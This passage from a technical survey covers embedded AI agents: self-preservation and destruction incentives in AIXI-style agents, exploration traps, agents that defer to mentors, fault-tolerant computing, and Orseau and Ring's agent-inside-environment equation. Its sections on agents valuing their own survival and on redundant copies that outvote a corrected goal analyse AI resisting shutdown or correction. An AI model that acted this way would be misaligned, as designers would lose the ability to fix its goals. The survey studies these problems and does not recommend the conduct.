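The worst-case agent assumes that after a gap it will keep receiving the lowest possible reward. If that reward is 0, the agent assigns the same values as it would if the gap meant death, which is why the standard formula fits both interpretations. But when designers lower every reward by 1, the worst case also falls by 1, so the agent's preferences don't change. The cave robot would value a gap at −1 a step and stay away from the ledge. The reversal from self-preservation to suicide therefore comes from the death interpretation, not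 from semimeasures themselves.

The worst-case rule also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, a program can approximate the value from below too. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some way of scaling up the remaining probabilities is better justified.

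Martin and colleagues show that a semimeasure can represent any risk of death, but this doesn't imply that the probability missing from AIXI's own prior is concentrated on real dangers. Their theorem about survivors suggests otherwise, because in a cave where the missing probability is defined as the chance of death, a surviving AIXI's estimate drifts away from the true risk.

### Agents that must try everything

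An agent that avoids an untried action may be missing something good, so theorists often ask for a guarantee that it won't miss out forever. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value achievable from wherever it has ended up. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. The guarantee doesn't rule out falling into a trap, since a trapped agent still meets it if no agent could do better from there.

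Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with even this modest guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They assume that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads towards the highest possible rewards forever. They then prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or reach a point where it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, losing those opportunities amounts to incapacitation, because an agent in the physical world can do very little if nothing within its reach could destroy it.

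The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose rewards can be as high as 1, but the cave robot can never do better than 0.4 a step. It drives into the flooded shaft three times and survives, then stops for good, although the shaft stays open. A second world could match the cave exactly until the fourth attempt and then give a reward of 1 at every step. The robot never makes that attempt, so it receives the same percepts and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world it passes up near-perfect rewards forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. That world is computable, so the guarantee covers it. A robot with the guarantee must therefore keep going back to the shaft, and the same argument applies to any computable plan of any fixed length. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and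 that chance shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Neither theorem specifies when exploration will destroy the agent, so an agent with the optimality guarantee might work for a long time first. But the argument applies to every method of exploration, so the agent or its designers can avoid this outcome only by giving up the guarantee.

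AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In a small example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks it equally likely that action 1 will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, which beats 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. It may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in an environment that can destroy the agent.

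### Getting the knowledge from elsewhere

Without help, no agent can be sure of avoiding traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with two worlds. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 per step and action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that begins with $a$ with probability $p$ is trapped immediately with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so its chance of being trapped is at least one half in at least one of them.

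Much of reinforcement learning assumes that every mistake is recoverable, or that someone resets the agent after each episode, so its guarantees don't apply where mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that some theories also measure an agent's performance only by its choices after each mistake. A permanently trapped agent then counts as performing perfectly, because none of its choices can change the outcome.

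Designers can instead tell the agent which actions are fatal, or give it a policy they know to be safe. This works for dangers they understand and can write down precisely. Kosoy observes that human knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to formalise, so it may be easier to let the agent consult a person while it learns.

Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee explores only by letting a mentor choose its action, which it is more likely to do when it expects to learn a lot. Otherwise it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. Under its prior, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where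 the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, while deferring on about 7% of steps. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee's exploration is safe only if its mentor can be trusted not to do what the designers fear. Even with such a mentor, its other actions may still be unsafe. For example, a robot that has watched its mentor cross dry ledges might wrongly conclude that wet ledges are safe too and drive across one without asking.

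Kosoy's agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, its advisor would sometimes take the same action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes choose the best action, but can otherwise be mediocre. If the agent plans sixteen times further ahead, the bound on the number of delegations roughly doubles and the bound on the average loss per step roughly halves. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on the loss. The agent also discards hypotheses once they become improbable enough, so there is a small chance it discards the true one.

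Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The share of steps on which it asks tends to zero, as does its average shortfall from the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already studied this way of avoiding disaster, and the later paper adds a guarantee of high reward.

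The time needed to lower the bound on the agent's average shortfall depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number, halving the bound takes 16 times as long, and with ten, it takes about four million times as long. The agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity, because two situations that look alike may differ in the one feature that determines whether the agent is destroyed.

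### Caution about untried actions

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) reverse the reasoning that led the curious robot back to the shaft. Their agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those hypotheses. It defers to a mentor if every policy could be worth 0, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

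For any event $E$ that has never happened, consider a world that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. No observation so far can count against this world. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps it in mind and values causing $E$ at 0, so it either does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

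$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of its altered version divided by $w(\mu)$. The method is attractive because the designers don't have to know what $E$ is. The agent only has to consider hypotheses complex enough to include a world that changes when $E$ happens.

The required caution can be extreme. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider hypotheses that cover all but one ten-millionth of its belief. If a long apprenticeship under the mentor has raised the probability of the true world to 0.5, the agent can leave out one part in 200,000. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable for any rich set of hypotheses. The theorem also covers welcome events, so the agent probably won't make a new kind of discovery before its mentor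 does.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In another example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Like Mentee, it comes to perform at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

The curious robot and the pessimistic agent may have seen exactly the same things, but the robot has to act as if the next attempt might lead to heaven, and the pessimistic agent as if it might lead to hell. Both possibilities fit the evidence, and more observation of the safe part of the cave wouldn't rule out either one.

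### How bad destruction is

A robot can know for certain that an action will destroy it and still not know how bad that would be, because the first is a question of fact and the second is a question of value. The agent that Martin and colleagues drive to suicide knows its environment exactly, including the ledge, and only the rewards have changed. A lucky survivor in the dangerous cave, by contrast, values its life as before but is wrong about the roof.

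Suppose the robot's future is worth $V$ if it survives, and its designers set the value of being destroyed at $D$. A shortcut gives an immediate bonus $g$ and destroys the robot with probability $p$. The robot should take it if

$$g > p\,(V - D).$$

Suppose three robots all have $V = 4$ and assign the same probability, $p = 0.01$, to being destroyed, but differ in $D$. The robot with $D = 0$ accepts the risk for any bonus above 0.04. The robot with $D = -100$ requires a bonus above 1.04, and the robot with $D = 10$ would give up as much as 0.06 for the chance to be destroyed.

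The agent can improve its estimate of $p$ from experience, but it can't learn $D$ that way, because no percept contains the value of being destroyed. Somebody has to choose $D$, and in the standard formula the position of zero on the reward scale determines it. The pessimistic agent's behavior also depends on where zero is. It avoids unprecedented events because the worst outcome it can imagine is a reward of 0 forever, so Cohen and Hutter have to assume that the rewards it actually receives stay above 0. If the designers lowered every actual reward below 0 but left the imagined reward at 0, the imagined outcome would no longer be the worst case, and it would give the agent no reason to avoid unprecedented events.

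No fixed value $D$ for the robot's destruction suits every purpose. A very low $D$ makes the robot put its own survival ahead of almost everything else, like the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code intact. For the robot to neither seek nor resist destruction, $D$ would have to equal $V$, the value it expects from surviving, but $V$ changes as the robot's prospects change. $D$ can't be infinitely negative, because AIXI gives every action some chance of ending its percepts, so every action would have the same infinitely negative expected value.

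Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI is more flexible. Under the death interpretation, its designers can assign a separate utility to every finite history, which rates a life that ends at that point. They could give a high score to histories in which the cave robot transmits its map and a low score to those in which the roof falls first. The robot would then have a reason to protect itself until it had sent the map, and perhaps to cross a dangerous chamber to get a signal. But the utility can depend only on what the robot did and perceived before the end. If the robot is destroyed as soon as it sends the map, its score is the same whether or not a rescue team uses the map.

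## Computing correctly on damaged hardware

The cave robot could only choose which risks to take, but its designers can reduce them by building it so that a flipped bit or a broken part doesn't change what it computes. The method they need depends on whether damage can reach the parts that carry out each step, the stored data, or the program as well.

### Voting among unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each make an error with probability $\varepsilon$ whenever they act. Uncorrected errors accumulate. If a one-bit memory refreshes itself at every step and flips by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, it is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^s$ after $s$ steps. With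 $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 57% after 100 steps, only slightly better than chance.

His first remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when two or three copies are:

$$3\eta^2(1-\eta) + \eta^3 = 3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ this is $0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298$, so the vote is wrong about 34 times less often than a single copy.

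But the device that counts the votes can also fail. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as well, this comes to 0.0103, slightly worse than using one copy and no vote. A single vote can't make the result more reliable than the vote counter. Voting helps in long computations, where repeated votes stop errors from accumulating. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the error rate settles near $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$ instead of drifting towards one half.

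Voting controls errors in this way only if $\varepsilon$ is below a *fault threshold* of 1/6. At $\varepsilon = 0.08$, the error rate settles at about 11%. At 1/6 or above, the vote counters add errors faster than the votes remove them, and the output becomes no better than a coin toss.

Most parts of a real machine do something other than count votes, and von Neumann's proof for whole networks requires each part's probability of error, $\varepsilon$, to be below 0.0073. The construction also roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps needs about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many parts.

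He therefore proposed *multiplexing*, which replaces each wire with a bundle of $N$ wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and pushes the bundle back towards having all or none of them carry a signal. Without the shuffling, the same faulty signals can keep returning to the same parts and reinforce each other. No result depends on a single part, so the whole machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts.

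Von Neumann's example is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds. If the parts err 0.5% of the time, each bundle needs about 14,000 wires for the machine to average eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable. He considered such large bundles impractical with the technology of his day.

### Copies that fail together

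The figure of 0.000298 assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a flaw that all three share, such as a bug in their common program. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.00124, about four times as often as before. Adding copies can't reduce this below 0.001, because the flaw affects every new copy too. If all the failures are shared, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy.

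Voting can even make errors more frequent. If three copies each failed 1% of the time, always in pairs and with each pair equally likely, the majority would be wrong 1.5% of the time.

A cause that affects every part at once is a different problem from a part that occasionally fails. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalls in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann asked about both. Von Neumann wanted to know how he could still think, speak and walk after drinking three glasses of whisky, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons. The whisky reaches all the neurons, so there may be no unaffected majority to outvote the rest.

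An attacker can cause the same problem deliberately. The deceiver flipped all three copies of the warehouse robot's label, so all three votes were for the wrong value.

### Recovering from any memory state

A power surge that scrambles the whole memory also leaves no reliable majority. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, showed that a system can nevertheless return to correct operation if its program is intact. The designer first specifies which states are *legitimate*. The system is *self-stabilising* if it meets two conditions:

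1. **Convergence:** from any state, and whatever order its parts act in, it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves.
2. **Closure:** every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

Suppose four controllers share a robot arm, and exactly one of them should have the turn to use it. They are arranged in a ring, and each stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the controller on its left. (Controller 3 is on the left of controller 0.) Dijkstra's rules are as follows:

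- Controller 0 has the turn if its number *equals* its neighbour's. It ends its turn by adding 1 to its own number, or going back to 0 from 3.
- Any other controller has the turn if its number *differs* from its neighbour's. It ends its turn by copying its neighbour's number.

A state is legitimate if exactly one controller has the turn. Suppose a fault leaves the numbers 0, 2, 1, 3, so three controllers have the turn at once. The controllers then move one at a time, in an arbitrary order.

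| Numbers in controllers 0 to 3 | Controllers with the turn | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | Controller 3 copies 1 |
| 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | Controller 2 copies 2 |
| 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1 and 3 | Controller 1 copies 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 1 | 2 and 3 | Controller 3 copies 2 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | Controller 2 copies 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 3 | Controller 3 copies 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Controller 0 adds 1 |
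| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Controller 1 copies 1 |

The ring recovers after four moves without any controller having to detect that something went wrong, and from then on the turn passes from one controller to the next.

This works from every starting state. Some controller always has the turn, because if controllers 1 to 3 all match their neighbours, all four numbers are equal and controller 0 has the turn. Controllers 1 to 3 can make only a few copies before controller 0 has to move, so controller 0 keeps adding 1. The other three controllers hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so controller 0 eventually reaches a number that none of them holds. It can't move again until that number has passed through controllers 1 and 2 to controller 3, and by then all four hold it. Dijkstra left his proofs out of the 1974 paper and published one in *A belated proof of self-stabilization* (1986).

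Self-stabilisation does not guarantee correct behaviour during recovery, so while two controllers have the turn, both may try to move the arm. The faults also have to stop long enough for the ring to return to a legitimate state. Orseau and Ring's environment, which edits the agent's memory every few steps, could prevent that forever.

The ring also recovers its behaviour but not the information it lost, since the final state doesn't show whose turn it was before the fault. As von Neumann observed, a system with a single stable state can't store information. A self-stabilising warehouse robot could resume reading labels and opening doors properly, but it would not recover the label it had lost.

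### Working around corrupted memory cells

An agent that needs its data has to preserve it through the damage, which is possible if the damage is limited. Finocchi and Italiano study algorithms that must work even though some memory values change while they run in *Sorting and searching in the presence of memory faults (without redundancy)*. In the model that grew out of this work, an adversary can alter any memory cells at any time, up to a total of $\delta$, and an altered cell looks like any other. The adversary can't alter a small safe memory, which holds the program and a few important values. Brodal, Fagerberg and colleagues point out in *Optimal Resilient Dynamic Dictionaries* that no reliable computation is possible without this safe memory, because the adversary could change the program.

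One defence is to store every value $2\delta+1$ times. The adversary can alter at most $\delta$ copies, so the majority is always correct, even if the faults are not independent. But protecting against 1,000 faults takes 2,001 copies of everything. Resilient algorithms store most of the data only once and guarantee correct results only for the values that remain uncorrupted.

A resilient sorting algorithm must put all the uncorrupted values in the right order, but may leave the corrupted ones anywhere. Good comparison-based algorithms sort $n$ values in time proportional to $n \log n$. Finocchi and Italiano proved that no resilient algorithm this fast can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ faults. Their own algorithm tolerated only about the cube root of $n \log n$. *Optimal resilient sorting and searching in the presence of dynamic memory faults* (Finocchi, Grandoni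 and Italiano, 2009) gives one that reaches the limit. For a million values, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of tolerable faults from about 270 to about 4,500.

Searching tolerates far fewer faults. An ordinary search of a sorted list looks at the middle value, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. A single corrupted value can send it into the wrong half and make it report that the target is missing. Brodal and colleagues' algorithm divides the values it uses for these comparisons into $\delta+1$ separate sets, so the adversary can't corrupt values in all of them. When the search reaches a position, the algorithm checks other values nearby. If they contradict the result, at least one value must be corrupted, so the algorithm goes back two steps and continues with another set. No corrupted value can misdirect the search twice. The search takes time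 proportional to $\log n + \delta$, which is the best possible. For a million values, $\log n$ is about 20, so the search can tolerate about 20 faults before they begin to dominate the running time.

### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a computation's state that the machine can return to after a fault. De Stefani and Silvestri (2013) use checkpoints for sorting in *Exploiting non-constant safe memory in resilient algorithms and data structures*. Their algorithm merges two sorted lists in rounds, saving its working data at the start of each round. If two neighbouring values are in the wrong order, at least one of them is corrupted, so the algorithm sets both aside. If it finds too many such pairs, it restores the saved data and repeats the round without those values, because they could make it fail again. At the end, it inserts the values it set aside into the merged list.

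If the safe memory has room for $S$ values, the adversary needs about $S/2$ faults to force one of these repeats. Making the safe memory 100 times larger therefore lets the algorithm tolerate about ten times as many faults without slowing down noticeably.

Restoring a checkpoint has no effect outside the machine. Suppose a robot saves its state at noon, delivers a parcel at ten past, and restores the noon state after a fault at quarter past. It then has no record of the delivery and may try to make it again. Its restored history would pass Orseau and Ring's consistency test, because it matches the true history up to noon. The robot could detect the gap only by checking a trustworthy clock or looking at the parcel. It has also lost whatever it observed after noon, unless it stored those observations elsewhere.

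A checkpoint can also contain errors. Memory errors usually trigger no alert, so the machine may save a corrupted value and restore it later. Keeping several older checkpoints helps if something eventually reveals the error, but restoring an older one loses more of the record. If a fault damages the program that restores checkpoints, the saved copies can't be used until something else repairs that program.

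### Damage to the machine's organisation

All these methods keep some part of the machine, such as the wiring or the program, free from faults. Without such a part, every part of the machine has to correct errors continuously. Running two complete computers and comparing them from time to time isn't enough for a long computation because, as Gács explains in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, both will probably develop faults between comparisons.

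Gács studies *cellular automata*, arrays of cells that repeatedly update their states. Each cell applies the same rule to its own state and those of its neighbours. In a noisy automaton, each update has a small chance of going wrong. These errors are hardest to overcome in a single row of cells, where it is hard to preserve even one bit.

Suppose every cell should be 0, but random faults have produced a long block of 1s. A cell at the edge of the block has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and these values don't show which side is wrong. A majority vote that counts cells on both sides equally doesn't solve this. Andrei Toom found a simple rule that works in a two-dimensional grid: each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. This rule wears away a block of errors from one corner. The *positive rates conjecture* held that no rule could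 preserve information in a single row of cells subject to random faults, but Gács disproved it.

In Peter Gács's fault-tolerant cellular automaton, groups of cells called *colonies* each simulate one cell of a second automaton. The simulated cells form larger colonies that simulate a third, and so on. A simulated cell goes wrong only if at least two faults occur close together, so each level roughly squares the error rate. Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of one in a thousand becomes one in a million at the next level and one in a trillion at the level after that.

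The colonies exist only as patterns in the states of the cells, so faults can damage their organisation as well as their data. Gács handles each kind of damage differently:

- **Data:** the colony stores extra copies and corrects errors from them.
- **Visible damage to a colony's structure:** if a cell's recorded position conflicts with its neighbours', the cell is emptied and the neighbours rebuild it.
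- **Hidden damage to the structure:** a misplaced colony may be so consistent internally that its own cells can't detect the problem. Gács extends the rules to cover such colonies, because removing them requires their participation.
- **The program:** he builds the simulation program into the fixed rule that every cell follows, so the colonies don't have to store it.

Gács protects the program by putting it in the cells' rule, and he assumes that a fault can change a cell's state but never its rule. His result therefore covers a cosmic ray that scrambles a group of cells, including the organisation that corrects errors, but not one that permanently burns out a cell or makes it follow a different rule.

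Under this assumption, he proves that a row of unreliable cells can carry out a computation of any length. The probability that a given part of the result is wrong is at most a constant multiple of the fault rate, however long the computation runs. The guarantee is useful if the fault rate is low enough to make that multiple small. The row needs only a constant factor more cells, but a computation of $t$ steps may take

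$$t\,(c \log t)^{5 \log\log\log t}$$

steps, where the logarithms are to base 2 and $c$ is a constant. If $c$ were 1, the bound for a computation of 65,536 steps would be about a trillion times as many steps.

A finite row of cells still loses all its stored information eventually, since there is always some chance that faults hit every cell at once. But the storage time of Gács's construction grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cells.

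A simpler three-dimensional design runs at full speed and stores each value in a whole plane of cells, using Toom's rule within the plane. All the cells must update at the same moment. Correcting errors also produces heat, which the inner cells of a large enough block could not get rid of.

The one-dimensional automaton proves what is possible, but it is not a practical design. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) reports that the automaton is so large and complicated that very few people have managed to simulate it.

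### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Intervention it covers | Kind of fault | Limit on faults | Does it cover changes to the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting and multiplexing | Wrong results from individual parts | Random and independent | Rate below a threshold | No, if every copy gets the same change |
| Self-stabilisation | Any change to the stored state | Random or adversarial | Any number, but they must stop | No |
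| Resilient algorithms | Changes to individual memory cells | Adversarial | At most $\delta$ | No |
| Checkpoints | Memory damage that a check detects | Random or adversarial, depending on the check | Depends on the check and the safe copies | Only if an intact program restores it |
| Gács's automaton | Damage to data and to the organisation of the colonies | Random and temporary | Rate low enough | No, faults never change the cells' rule |

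None of these methods can compensate for a loose wire between the computer and the motor, because the fault occurs after the computation has finished. Designers would have to duplicate the motors too, or let the agent plan around the fault. The methods also don't help against an environment built to defeat one particular agent, because such an environment can defeat the agent without causing any fault.

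A small change to the program can defeat a method that tolerates any change to the data. If an attacker makes controller 0 in Dijkstra's ring follow the copying rule like the others, the numbers can all become equal, after which no controller has the turn and the arm stops permanently.

An agent that loses part of its hardware may need to reconfigure the rest. If an accident leaves one of three voting copies permanently wrong, the majority is correct only when both of the others are. If those two each err 1% of the time, the vote fails about 2% of the time. The agent would do better to disconnect the broken copy and rely on one of the others, which fails only 1% of the time, until someone replaces the broken one.

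### Paying for protection

Protection uses money, energy or time that the agent could use for something else. Suppose a seabed probe must compute its route back to the surface. A correct route is worth 1,000, and an incorrect one loses the probe and is worth 0. Its processor makes an error with probability 0.01. It could run the calculation on three processors and use the majority result, but this would drain battery power that it could otherwise use for measurements worth 6.

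With one processor, the expected loss from an error is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$. With three independent processors and a perfect vote counter, it is $1{,}000 \times 0.000298 \approx 0.3$. Voting therefore saves about 9.7 at a cost of 6, so the probe should use three processors. Adding two more would reduce the expected loss to about 0.01, but saving another 0.3 isn't worth another 6.

The decision also depends on how often the vote counter fails. If it fails 0.5% of the time, the three-processor vote saves only about 4.7 and isn't worth using.

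The probe may also be unsure what causes the errors. Let $q$ be its probability that they come from something that affects all three processors alike, such as a shared bug or an intruder. Voting saves nothing in that case, so its expected saving is $9.7(1-q)$. With a perfect counter, the probe should spend 6 on the vote only if $q$ is below about 38%. If $q$ is higher, it may do better to spend the energy on a processor with a different design and a separately written program.

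### Preserving the wrong computation

The probe's design assumed that a correct route was valuable, which these methods cannot establish. Three processors running a program with the wrong goal will agree with one another, and voting will protect that goal from random faults as well as it would protect the right one. If the designers correct the goal in only one processor, the other two will outvote it.

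The same problem can arise with self-stabilisation. In Dijkstra's scheme, the designer specifies the legitimate states, and the system will move away from any other state, even one the designer later wants. In Gács's automaton, designers can't change the built-in program by editing the cells' states, because the program isn't stored there.

Designers can include a way to update every copy at once, perhaps one that requires a signature from a key the agent doesn't hold. But anyone who steals the key can also change every copy, and voting won't correct the change because all the copies will have received it. So even an agent that preserves its program very well through error correction can need some other way to decide which changes to accept.

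## World models in which the environment runs the agent

In every model so far, there is some part of the agent that the environment cannot affect, but a real robot has no such part. Its memory, program and processor are all physical, and the laws that govern an anvil falling on its computer also govern the computer's calculations. A single model of every intervention would therefore have to treat the agent's reasoning as a process that the environment carries out.

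Orseau and Ring arrived at such a model in 2012 by moving the agent into its environment in three stages.

### From a proposal to a single equation

In the first stage, only the agent can change its program. At each step, the current program $\pi_t$ reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. The agent remembers an observation by writing it into the next program, so $\pi_t$ contains the agent's memory as well as its code. Each program must fit into a fixed number of bits and finish within a fixed number of computing steps.

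In the second stage, as in the delusion-box model, the agent proposes a program $\pi'_t$ and the environment returns the actual next program $\pi_{t+1}$, but this program now contains the agent's memory too. Actions and observations no longer need their own symbols, because the environment can read the action in the proposal and write the observation into the program it returns. If $h_t$ is the sequence of all programs and proposals up to the proposal at step $t$, the value of running $\pi_t$ is

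$$V(\pi_t, h_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_t)\big].$$

The first factor is the probability that the current program makes a given proposal, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment then installs a given program. A separate, infinitely fast device still computes the proposal.

The third stage removes that device. The environment now does the computing, so the probability of each proposal also comes from the environment. One part of $\rho$ describes what the machine computes, and another describes what the surroundings do to the result. Orseau and Ring merge the two into a single step:

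$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is everything stored in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of these states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it.
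- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into $\pi_t$.
- $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1 for the whole sequence so far.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights add up to 1.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses every action, while this equation takes only one, over the agent's initial program. The environment then determines everything else, including how much computing the agent gets to do.

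Whether the environment erases a memory, rewrites the code or crushes the processor, the equation represents the result as a change in $\pi_t$ to a different string of bits. An ordinary step of the agent's own reasoning is also a change of this kind, and $\rho$ gives the probability of both. The equation therefore contains no distinction between interference and normal operation, and anyone who wants to draw one needs a standard from outside it.

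### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on and off. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a particular pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise.

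Suppose gliders arrive at random, and the weights are 0.1 for the first step after the start, 0.09 for the next, and so on, falling by a tenth each time. A heart that survives each step with probability $s$ is then worth

$$\frac{0.1\,s}{1-0.9\,s}.$$

A bare heart with $s = 0.9$ is worth 0.47. If a wall raises $s$ to 0.98, the value rises to 0.83. A pattern that detects gliders and moves out of the way might have $s = 0.995$ and a value of 0.95, but it will need more cells. The best pattern depends on how many cells $\tilde l$ allows.

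The winning pattern could be a wall that happens to stand in the right place, with no description of the heart's importance. Orseau and Ring see this as a way around the problem of self-reference. An agent changes the world by calculating the effects of its actions, so it seems to need to calculate the effects of that calculation too. Their equation only ranks initial programs by their results, so the best program models itself if that helps in its world, and not otherwise.

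### Why no agent can do well everywhere

In the second stage, the environment can already read the agent's code, so no agent can be guaranteed to eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment, as some dualistic agents are. For any reward-seeking agent $\pi$, there is an environment that checks the code and gives a reward of 0 forever if it finds $\pi$ and 1 forever otherwise, so every other agent does better there.

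An ordinary environment receives only the agent's actions, so two programs that take the same actions earn the same rewards. An environment that runs the agent can reward them differently, so an agent could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by changing a single bit of its code that doesn't affect its actions.

Agents can still be compared despite this result, because their average performance can differ. An environment that singles out one program of 1,000 patternless bits takes roughly 1,000 bits to describe, so a universal prior gives it almost no weight. Environments that penalise a whole class of programs, such as all those whose first bit is 1, are much simpler, so they affect the ranking more.

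### What the equation leaves open

The equation specifies the agent exactly only at the start. After that, $\pi_t$ is a window onto some part of the world, and Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur. The heart may drift out of its original square. The window could also cover the entire grid, with a utility that counts all the live cells. Whether the agent has died depends on what counts as the agent, which the equation doesn't define. It requires only a utility for each sequence of states.

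The model also gives no method for finding the best initial program. With a limit of 100 bits, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ candidates, and evaluating them requires $\rho$, a model of the universe. MIRI objects that whoever does this is in effect a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and then places an agent in it, which embedded agents can't do. Orseau and Ring partly accept the point. They write that only the processes that produce the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it captures the problems of embeddedness by assuming very little.

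The equation is therefore a standard for judging programs. It does not provide the method an agent inside the world needs to learn about that world and choose actions.

### Learning a world that contains the learner

*Naturalised induction* is MIRI's name for the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. One difficulty is that physics describes particles and fields, whereas a robot's evidence consists of pixels. Predicting the pixels from the laws of physics also requires *bridge rules*, which specify where in the universe the robot is and how the state of the universe translates into what its camera records.

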